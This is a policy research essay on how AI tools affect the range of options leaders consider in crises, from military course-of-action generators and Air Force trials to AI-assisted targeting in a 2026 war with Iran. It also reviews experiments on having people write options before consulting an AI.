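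Only one study found so far lets models write crisis advice in their own words. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) described rising tension between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked five models to recommend a course of action to the American president. They collected 20 answers from each model in each of 20 simulations and scored how much the answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gives a score of about 0.08 and changing the meaning gives about 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference.

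All five models gave answers that differed in meaning, even when the researchers removed the countries' names. Some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common. This inconsistency is a drawback for a president who wants one reliable recommendation, but it could help a staff that asks several times to get a longer list. Shrivastava and colleagues did not sort the recommendations by kind, though, so 20 different answers could all be ways of combining talks at the United Nations with stronger naval defences. They also did not check whether any answer contained an option that specialists had missed.

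All the models in these studies now have successors. Newer models may be better at inventing options, but a higher score on a multiple-choice test would not show that they are.

### Why October 1962 is a poor test

The Cuban missile crisis is a poor test of a model's ability to find options, because the crisis and its ending appear repeatedly in the model's training text. A model given the facts known on 16 October 1962 could propose a blockade and a missile trade by repeating a textbook, whereas Kennedy's advisers had to find those options without knowing which would work. A judge who knows the ending will also probably find the model's answer wise.

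Changing the names is not enough to disguise a historical crisis. Payne called his leaders President Alpha and Premier Beta, but Alpha is a young, Harvard-educated president with early setbacks in foreign policy, and Beta is an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. Anyone who has read about Kennedy and Khrushchev would recognise them. Recognising a crisis does not guarantee that a model will copy its ending, as Payne's games show, but it means that a good answer cannot show whether the model reasoned well or recalled what happened.

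A fairer test could change how the crisis works as well as who is in it. Suppose the missiles are in a landlocked country that gets its supplies by rail. If a model still recommends a naval blockade, it is repeating the history, but if it suggests closing the railway and leaving the next move to the other side, it has applied the principle of the blockade to a new situation. After the model gives its options, the researchers should also ask it which historical event the case resembles, and set aside the cases it recognises.

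New crises would be safer still, either invented by specialists or taken from real events that happened after a model's training ended. The scenarios would have to stay private until the test was over. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of their 2025 scenarios for this reason. But they published all the scenarios in their nuclear benchmark, which lets others check the work but also lets later models train on them.

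The model would then write its own list of options several times, in response to differently worded requests. Groups of diplomats and officers would also write lists, with the same briefing and time limit. Judges who did not know which lists came from people would sort the options into predefined categories and rate whether each option could work. Researchers could then count the categories of workable options that only the model listed and those that only the people listed. No study found so far has done this.

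## What have military option generators produced in exercises and in war?

The US Air Force has asked AI tools and military staff to solve the same planning problems, and in one 2025 trial the best tool's plans were workable twice as often as the staff's. But each plan was for a military task that somebody had already set, such as striking a given target. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used related software to help strike thousands of targets. None of the sources found shows that an AI wrote the list of options President Trump chose from.

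### How a generator scores a plan

A course-of-action generator is software that takes a goal and the available forces, builds many candidate plans, predicts the outcome of each, and shows the user the plans with the best scores. Armed forces publish little about the systems they use, but *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a design from the Swedish Defence Research Agency.

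In the scenario, 16 enemy platoons advance across Rådmansö, near the Swedish town of Norrtälje. The map marks 14 areas where fighting could take place, and the software decides which area each defending platoon should go to. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to place 16 platoons in 14 areas, so the software can't try them all.

The software starts with 256 placements that cover the possibilities evenly, and simulates the battle that would follow each. It takes the losses in each fight from a US Army school's tables. It then creates new placements, mostly by moving one platoon in a promising plan or by combining two promising plans. It simulates these too, keeps the best 256, and repeats until it stops finding better ones. With ten defending platoons, this took about seven and a half minutes and some 4,500 placements.

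The best plan is the one with the lowest score:

score = *R* + 0.2 × *L* − 0.1 × *E*

Here *R* is the enemy's remaining strength, *L* is the defenders' losses, and *E* is the enemy's losses. If each side starts with a strength of 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Outcome | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Enemy destroyed, defenders undamaged | −0.1 |
| Both sides destroyed | 0.1 |
| Enemy agrees to turn back, nobody fights | 1 |
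| Defenders destroyed, enemy undamaged | 1.2 |

Mutual destruction scores far better than a peaceful enemy withdrawal, because the formula counts only how much of the enemy force survives. The software could not propose a withdrawal anyway. Its only actions are platoon movements, and the simulated enemy keeps advancing until the defenders destroy it. This design suits a battalion commander, who has orders to hold ground and no authority to negotiate. But the formula would have scored Khrushchev's withdrawal of his undamaged missiles in 1962 as a failure.

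Even within the task, the best plans tend to look alike. Schubert and colleagues worry that a commander shown only the top plan can do little but accept or reject it. Nixon had the same complaint about single recommendations. To give the commander more choice, their software groups plans with similar placements and scores, and shows the best from each group. With seven defending platoons, the fewest that could stop the attack, only two of the 51 groups it found contained a winning plan.

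Two such placements could pass the American military's distinguishability test, but the effective number of options would still be 1.

The simulated enemy's fixed routes may also make the plans look better than they are. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tested plans in 50 invented scenarios. The plans won 92 per cent of the time when the enemy made a single random response, but 82 per cent when it chose the best of eight. On average, about six of the eight responses were clearly inferior to another on the list. The test used simple random plans, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a working system, but they illustrate how a long list can contain few serious options.

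Newer designs keep the same order of work. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a South Korean system in which a language model helps interpret the operational plan. Like a human staff, the system develops options only after this analysis has defined the mission, so the mission still limits the kinds of options it can produce.

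### Ten plans in eight seconds

The Air Force tested AI planning tools in 2025 in trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In DASH 2, teams had two weeks to build software that could match weapons to targets. Staff using traditional methods wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI tools produced about 400 times as many plans per minute.

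Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. An officer needs more expertise to catch an error like that than to reject an absurd plan.

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) gives the Air Force's own, more favourable account, in which the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the staff also made mistakes. Henley also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. Henley puts the share of valid solutions for one tool at 70 per cent before a possible correction. At that rate, 90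 of the 300 would be wrong.

All these solutions were ways to destroy a target somebody had already identified. They could use different aircraft or weapons, but none could be a blockade or an offer of talks.

DASH 3, in September 2025, set more varied problems. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan an air strike, reroute aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes to make their plans, and 48 per cent of those were viable.

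The Air Force rated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave the outlet several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, and the best software retained the material while the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had also reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its software could use them.

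The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. The published accounts omit the other tools' scores and whether the raters knew which plans came from software. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat stressed people on unfamiliar problems, but weaker evidence that it would beat an experienced staff on familiar ones.

Ohlund's example of a useful set of options was several directions from which a bomber could approach, each with its own risks and need for support. Having that choice could save the crew's lives, but a president deciding whether to bomb at all would still have only one kind of option. Similarly, a planner working on the ship problem could vary the escort and air cover, but negotiating the ship's safe passage was presumably outside the task.

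One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that the AI's plans were often about 80 per cent of a solution and gave her team a solid starting point. Starting from a nearly finished plan saves time, but it may encourage people to improve that plan instead of looking for another, as the Oklahoma students did when they elaborated on a partner's ideas. Neither account of DASH 3 includes a test of this effect.

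### From target lists to more target lists

Five months after DASH 3, American forces went to war with Iran with the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software through which US Central Command used Claude. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system combines data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map and marks possible targets. A user can select a target and compare the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or weapon that could strike it. The software can also rank these options. A former Maven official said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

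The courses of action generated in the Iran war seem to have been instructions for carrying out strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven generated them for strike units, with details such as the direction of attack and the munitions to use. Central Command also used Claude to simulate battle scenarios, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Simulating scenarios is closer to exploring alternatives, but the report does not establish whether any of the scenarios involved no attack.

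American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, put the total at more than 5,500 by 11 March, as DefenseScoop reported. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The pace can be calculated from these figures:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
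|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next 11 days | about 4,500 | 410 |
| Next 26 days | about 7,500 | 290 |

The pace may have fallen because worthwhile targets were running out, but munitions, weather or politics could also explain it. These figures count targets struck in a campaign that used Maven, whether or not Maven chose them. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets.

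The White House's count included more than 2,000 command centres and similar targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The targets differ, but bombing them is still one kind of option. Klare adds that after a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The cycle starts and ends with a target list, so somebody outside it has to ask whether to continue bombing. The tool Tucker described in June 2026, which uses AI agents to give commanders new target options within seconds, would make the cycle even faster.

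A fast list is also only as accurate as the data behind it. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

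Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that Cooper told the White House that a two-week bombing campaign around the Strait of Hormuz had mostly exhausted its designated targets. His assessment did not cover the rest of Iran. About 20 per cent of the targets designated for the original campaign remained, and Cooper said that a return to major combat could deal with those. Without a decision to do so, he saw no point in continuing. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July, after a meeting where advisers and officers had presented a new strike plan for the day.

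In the military commentary *Squinting at the Iran Decision Brief*, CDR Salamander interprets Cooper's advice as an ordinary staff briefing, with several courses of action and a recommendation. If so, the process worked reasonably well, because a human commander noticed that more strikes would achieve little even though his software was designed to help him find and carry out more of them.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more and faster strikes will bring strategic success, and he thinks leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory.

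The war's course fits his argument. Nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. But nobody knows whether the same leaders would have chosen differently with slower software. O'Connor notes that the United States also struggled to turn overwhelming firepower into victory in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where it didn't have these tools. Maven's designers never promised that it would provide a strategy. The danger Feldstein describes arises when a leader treats a supply of targets as a reason to keep bombing.

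### Who wrote the president's options?

Accounts of Trump's main decisions about Iran attribute the options to people. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) reports that the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, came to the White House on 11 February, 17 days before the war began, and gave Trump a classified presentation in the Situation Room. Netanyahu had been pressing for a major assault for months.

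By August, American officials had few good military options that would not risk large-scale Iranian retaliation, and they aimed to return to negotiations, according to Al-Monitor's *US military options narrow as Trump calls off Iran strikes* (2026). For months, Trump alternated between threatening Iran and predicting a deal. In November he chose economic pressure instead, according to Ravid's *Trump swung between war and diplomacy* (2026). The United States would continue its economic crackdown and naval blockade, and add an operation to cut the land routes Iran used to move advanced weapons.

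This list included three different kinds of option (war, a deal and economic pressure), so it was wider than any target list. Ravid reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the treasury secretary, the CIA director and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner argued for economic pressure. Rival factions in the administration supported other courses.

The third option was not entirely new. Rubio told foreign ministers that it continued what the United States was already doing, and he contrasted it with a return to war and a "ridiculous peace deal". His description puts present policy in the middle, as in Kissinger's joke. But Rubio was explaining a decision to allies, and the options Trump saw may have looked different.

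None of these accounts mentions an AI writing the president's options, though staff could have used one without telling reporters. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that senior members of two House committees asked in October for a closed briefing on the matter, including the retention of AI-related documents. Using AI to inform an operation could mean anything from checking a fact to drafting a list of options, so the request doesn't establish whether an AI wrote any of the president's options. It might eventually be possible to find out from the documents, if officials kept them.

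Proposals to use AI higher up already exist. CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council* suggests a language model that would summarise past debates and draft questions for departments. The departments' answers would help officials adjust a menu of responses. Departments would still supply much of the content, which might preserve some of their disagreements.

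The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes an outsider's test of a more direct approach. Claude took about four minutes to write a memo from an imaginary national security adviser about joining Israel in an attack on Iran. It predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz, and gave probabilities for four scenarios. The tester told Claude to use only material from before the war, but if the test took place later, Claude might still have drawn on later events. The memo could have warned a president about the risks of attacking, but the tester asked only about the consequences of that option and did not request others.

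A president who consults a model himself may ask in the same way. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them as if they were objective analysis. The warning is an argument in an opinion article, not a finding about Trump.

A narrow menu of options can also have causes unrelated to AI. Curlee (2026), who served at the National Security Council, argues in *The Purge* that the mass removals of council staff in 2025 broke the system that coordinated policy between departments, and that this contributed to the war. If a committee doesn't meet, it can't add a diplomatic option to a list of strikes, whether people or AI wrote the list.

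### Does faster planning free time for politics?

Supporters of these tools argue that faster planning gives people more time for the questions that software can't answer. After DASH 3, Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force told Henley that using more AI would free time for the human aspects of warfare. If his argument holds in a crisis, a president's advisers could spend less time on sorties and more on what to offer the other side. Cooper also praised AI for turning hours or days of work into seconds, but he wanted American leaders to use that speed to decide before the enemy could react, which would leave no extra time for diplomacy.

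The available measurements cover the speed and quality of military work. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item about an e-book from the company Scale AI, reports that planning teams finished their mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups and that their work was at least as good. The figure appeared in promotional material, although the item attributes it to independent testing. No source found measures what people did with the time saved, or whether any leader considered more political options as a result.

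AI may save less planning time than the DASH results suggest. Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan it can carry out. If all 13 steps took equally long, doing one instantly would save less than 8 per cent of the total time.

The people who save time may also not be the people who develop political options. Target planners at Central Command do not negotiate with Iran, and the time they save does not help a diplomat unless one was waiting for the other. Chivvis and Kavanagh's concern about which agency owns the best AI applies here too. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, according to CSIS.

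In October 1962, a modern option generator could have given McNamara the sortie figures for the five air strikes on the evening he asked for them. That would have saved the staff a night's work, but Kennedy might also have received a finished strike plan while he still intended to bomb.

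## Which ways of using an AI widen the search for options?

The two most promising methods seem to be having people write their own options before they see the AI's, and having the AI ask them questions before anyone settles on a list. Experiments support both, but mostly on small problems with nothing at stake. Both also take minutes that a leader may not want to spend.

### Writing a list before reading the AI's

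If people write down their own options before reading the AI's list, the list can't crowd those options out, so *c* in the break-even calculation drops close to zero. For the stronger group (*h* = 0.6), with a crowding out of 0.6 and an independent AI list with a coverage of 0.4, reading the list first lowers the chance of having the best option in front of them from 0.60 to 0.54, while writing first raises it to 0.76. Even a hurried first attempt, with only a 0.4 chance of finding the best option, would give 0.64 once the group had also read the list.

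Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, such as that urine does not soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others only after saving three ideas of their own. Those who had to wait produced more ideas, and their ideas overlapped less with the AI's. They also took longer (711 seconds against 575), which may explain some of the gain.

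Trying a problem alone first may also make people more willing to ask an AI for help. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two puzzles with a wrong answer that most readers find tempting. People without AI got 33 per cent right, and people with ChatGPT available from the start got 49 per cent. A third group could answer alone first and then answer again with ChatGPT. They got 38 per cent right alone and 67 per cent with ChatGPT, and they used about twice as many prompts as the group that had ChatGPT throughout. But ChatGPT's replies were always correct, and participants chose from five printed answers, so nobody had to come up with an option themselves.

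Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's can fail if people use the extra thought to defend what they wrote first. It also protects lists of options from the AI's influence better than it protects numerical estimates. The pathologists who first judged tumour samples alone still moved their estimates about halfway to the AI's when they saw it later.

### Questions instead of answers

In their first experiment, Maier and colleagues asked five groups of about 100 people each to think of new uses for car parts. One group worked alone and another had an ordinary chatbot. In the other three groups, people wrote a first idea, and the model then rewrote it, responded with suggestions, or explored it through analogies and questions. Four specialists from a car maker's innovation department rated the ideas. Diversity is the average distance between one person's idea and the others in the group.

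| How the model helped | Quality | Diversity | Sense of ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Only rewriting and questions improved quality significantly compared with using no model, and the ideas from questions were no more diverse than those from the ordinary chatbot. People in the suggestions group were most like a leader reading an AI's list. In a sample of 20 conversations from that group, 80 per cent of people added little or nothing of their own.

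In the second experiment, on products for students, suggestions did not narrow people's ideas as they had in the first, and questions did not do significantly better than a model that rewrote ideas in several steps. Each person submitted only one idea, so the experiment measured diversity between people. Ten advisers who each answer an AI's questions may therefore make ten different proposals, but the experiment can't show that any one of them considered more kinds of option.

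The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies psychology to policy, tested a question-asking chatbot on a much larger scale. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no chatbot, one could click to open it, and one had to send it a message before answering. The fourth also had to use a chatbot, but one instructed to make people reflect rather than give them answers. The figures for sunk costs and outcome bias are the number of percentage points by which an irrelevant detail moved people's choices.

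| | No chatbot | On request | Required | Required, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 5 min 59 s | 7 min 20 s | 9 min 49 s | 9 min 48 s |
| Share who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |
| Decoy effect (magazine subscriptions) | None | Possibly larger | Larger | No clear change |
| Sunk costs (keeping a worse room because it is paid for) | 29 points | No significant change | 16 points | No significant change |
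| Outcome bias (dropping the better route after one bad trip) | 32 points | Above 10 points | 10 points | Above 10 points |
| Trolley problem (judging two similar cases differently) | Large gap | No significant change | No significant change | Smaller gap when the milder case came first |

The fifth test measured anchoring. People saw either 100 or 50,000, then estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day. Seeing the higher number raised the median estimate by 24,000 in the group without a chatbot, but by only 2,000 in the group that had to consult the ordinary chatbot.

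Direct answers worked best on problems with a right answer, but they backfired on the decoy problem, where the chatbot identified the decoy and then recommended the option it was meant to promote. The reflective version helped only with the trolley problem. A leader searching for options in a crisis has no right answer to look up, so the task is closer to the trolley problem and to inventing uses for car parts. A third of the people in the two slowest groups gave up, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable. BIT found no lasting difference between the groups when everyone later answered similar questions without AI.

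Questions from an AI help little if the person asked can't answer them. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people checked facts with different styles of advice. Probing questions took 18 seconds longer per claim than a direct answer and did not improve accuracy, and participants complained about them. Programmers, who knew their own projects, got more out of questions in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026). One said they would have missed at least five decisions without the questions, although four others found some of them irrelevant. A crisis AI should therefore direct its questions to the adviser who is likely to know the answer, such as a former ambassador, rather than to the whole group.

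Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 three-person groups to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member held facts the others lacked. In some groups, an AI that did not know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of these groups, against 32.6 per cent of groups without the AI. Some of that gain may only reflect more agreement, because the score counted only unanimous choices and groups with the AI were much more often unanimous. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate made people with minority views feel less alone, but one participant came to ignore it as the discussion went on.

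### Starting from objectives

Johannes Siebert and Ralph Keeney tested whether people find more options if they first write down what they want to achieve. Universität Bayreuth's *Entscheiden ohne Tunnelblick* gives an example from their research, in which students advise an intern who wants a permanent job at the company. Most suggest working longer hours, trying harder or taking on responsibility. Few suggest asking the boss what it would take to be hired, although the boss may not know that the intern is interested.

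In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015), about 200 students listed options for an internship decision and then saw a master list of options. They had thought of only 37 per cent of the options they now considered relevant. Only 44 per cent of the students had thought of the option they rated best, and 10 per cent had thought of all their top three. The options they had missed were, on average, as good as those they had found.

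In further tests with about 400 students, those who had their own objectives in mind found twice as many options as those who had not thought about their objectives. A master list of objectives, with instructions for using it, raised the number of options by 53 per cent. Extra time did not have the same effect. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* found that objectives improved the options of experienced people as well as beginners.

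Considering objectives one at a time may help. In *The Effects of Elicitation Aids, Knowledge, and Problem Content on Option Quantity*, people thought of more responses to a sexual harassment case when they saw two conflicting objectives separately than when they saw them together or not at all. In October 1962, the objectives "remove the missiles" and "give Khrushchev a way out" conflicted. Someone who considers only the first will think of strikes, and considering the second leads towards a trade.

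The obvious role for an AI is to propose options for each objective the officials have written. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tried a similar division of labour on products for students. AI ideas were less diverse than people's, but having the AI meet needs that people had identified restored diversity particularly well.

Writing objectives takes perhaps five minutes. The method fails if an objective names a course of action, as "destroy the missile sites" does. It may also fail if the AI writes the objectives, since the INSEAD students lost strategic focus when AI helped them formulate the problem.

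### Asking for missing kinds

Asking for "more options" tends to produce more versions of what is already there. Asking which kinds of response are missing is more likely to help, but people need a reason to believe something is missing. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship, 6.4 on average, and then try to add more.

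| Instruction | Objectives added on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| People usually miss more than half; add any more | 2.77 |
| The same warning; add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same warning; add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same warning; add at least nine | 4.87 |
| The same warning, with four category names | 3.56 |

The added objectives were as important to the students as the first ones. Category names helped little once students had read the warning. In another of the experiments, students who started with four examples missed more relevant objectives than students who started with a blank page. They later recognised 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for the blank-page group. An AI's list also gives readers examples, which is another reason to show it late.

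These students were listing objectives, so applying the result to options is an inference. A sensible request to an AI would name the kinds of option already on the list and ask for one option of each new kind. Writing the request takes seconds, and reading the answer takes a minute or two. Asking for a large number may lead the AI to pad the list, and it may label a night raid as a new kind of option when a raid is already listed.

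### Several models and several viewpoints

Assigned viewpoints work better on models than they did on the Oklahoma students who played guerrillas and hostages. Moon's *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) used sets of personas designed to differ from one another as much as possible. On a test of unusual uses for objects, these personas raised the diversity of a model's answers by 78.8 per cent compared with a plain request, and nearly all the answers were still valid. Terwiesch and colleagues also increased diversity by pooling ideas from models made by different companies.

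Models generate options almost instantly, but four lists of ten take ten minutes to read at 15 seconds an option, so somebody has to merge them first. The merged list may still contain only a few kinds of option, because models from different makers produce much the same ones. Under George's multiple advocacy, an adviser who believes in an option is there to defend it when the leader objects, but a viewpoint written into a prompt has no such advocate.

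### A blank line on the menu

A menu can end with an empty line for an option that nobody has listed yet. The line is easy to add and reminds leaders that the list may be incomplete, but by itself it probably does little. In the shortened fault trees, the branch for "all other problems" did little to correct people's estimates. When Bond and colleagues merely asked students to review their lists, only one in five added anything.

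The line might work better with a name and a time beside it, so that one official has to propose something by a quarter to five. Nobody seems to have tested this. The official might write down something trivial to meet the deadline, or everyone might come to treat the line as a formality and stop reading it.

### Sixty minutes with a seized ship

Suppose a larger neighbour has seized a survey ship and its 34 crew in disputed waters and says it will move the crew to an inland prison at six o'clock. The prime minister meets four advisers at four and wants to decide by five, which leaves an hour to act.

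| Minutes | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The group agrees what has happened and which facts nobody has confirmed | Inference from cases such as the misidentified Chinese cargo |
| 5–10 | Each adviser writes objectives alone, then the group merges them | Experiments with students |
| 10–20 | Each adviser writes options alone, one objective at a time; in another room, an aide gives the same objectives to two models | Experiments with students and on product ideas |
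| 20–25 | The prime minister says that they have probably missed half, and each adviser adds three options | Experiments on objectives; inference for options |
| 25–35 | The group reads one page from the aide, with only the kinds it did not already have | Small experiments for the order; inference for the one-page limit |
| 35–45 | The AI puts questions to named advisers | Experiments on inventions and hiring; inference for a crisis |
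| 45–52 | The group keeps the best option of each kind and adds a blank line | Inference |
| 52–60 | An adviser argues for each option; the prime minister chooses a first step and a time to reopen the list | Inference from past crises |

By minute 20 the advisers have eight different options. Five use force: two raids, a naval escort, a strike on patrol boats and the seizure of a ship in return. Two are protests and one is a set of sanctions. The effective number of option types is 2.1. The aide's page adds an appeal to a maritime court. At minute 38 the AI asks the former ambassador how this neighbour has released prisoners before, and she remembers that it once freed a fishing crew when a third country asked. The group then works out a new option in which a friendly government requests the crew's release on humanitarian grounds, and the prime minister privately promises to postpone the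 survey.

The final menu has a raid, sanctions, the court and the private exchange, so the effective number of options is 4. The intelligence chief has until half past five to fill the blank line. The story only shows how the steps fit together, because no study has tested the whole sequence and one step could undo another. For example, ten minutes of questions might use up the patience that the advisers need for the final argument.

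### Skipped steps, long lists and closed doors

A leader short of time will want to skip straight to the AI's list. In the puzzle experiment, the group that was free to skip the first step still did best, but its members weren't in a crisis. Software can make skipping harder. Qin and colleagues did this by disabling the button. Staff can also do the first 25 minutes of work before the leader arrives. If only ten minutes are available, the three minutes of writing alone are probably the part to keep, because they need no preparation and protect ideas that nobody can recover later.

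Warnings do little to stop people anchoring on numbers. BIT told participants that the number they saw was random, but it still strongly influenced the estimates of those without a chatbot. Showing people the background information before the number helps somewhat more. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), estimates ended up 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true value when people saw the anchor first, and 68 per cent when they saw the background information first. Advisers should therefore write down their own estimate of the chance of war before they see the model's, and the first version of a menu could leave out the model's estimates.

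A wide search also produces a long list, and whoever shortens it gains the power that Kissinger had under Nixon. Some people would give AI part of this job, at least for military commanders. They argue that commanders rely on intuition and that AI should strengthen it. A system could rank courses of action against terrain, weather, available forces and the risk to civilians. It could also draw diagrams of the operation and use a smartwatch to warn an exhausted general that he needs sleep. The commander would still decide. This argument leaves open whether the possible benefits outweigh risks such as automation bias and fading skills, and nobody has tested the idea in a decision to go to war. Ranking also suits a commander with a set mission better than a leader who is still choosing between a raid and a trade. For the leader, a safer rule is to keep the best option of each kind, provided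 that the group records what was cut and who cut it.

An option can be on the list and still be politically impossible. The advisers who opposed the missile trade on 27 October 1962 already knew about it, so a better list would not have won them over. Secrecy and delay made the trade acceptable to a smaller group that evening. Before rejecting an option, a group could spend a minute considering what would have to change to make it acceptable, such as who makes the offer, who knows about it, or when it takes effect. An AI can suggest such changes quickly, but the advisers have to judge whether an ally or a parliament would tolerate them.
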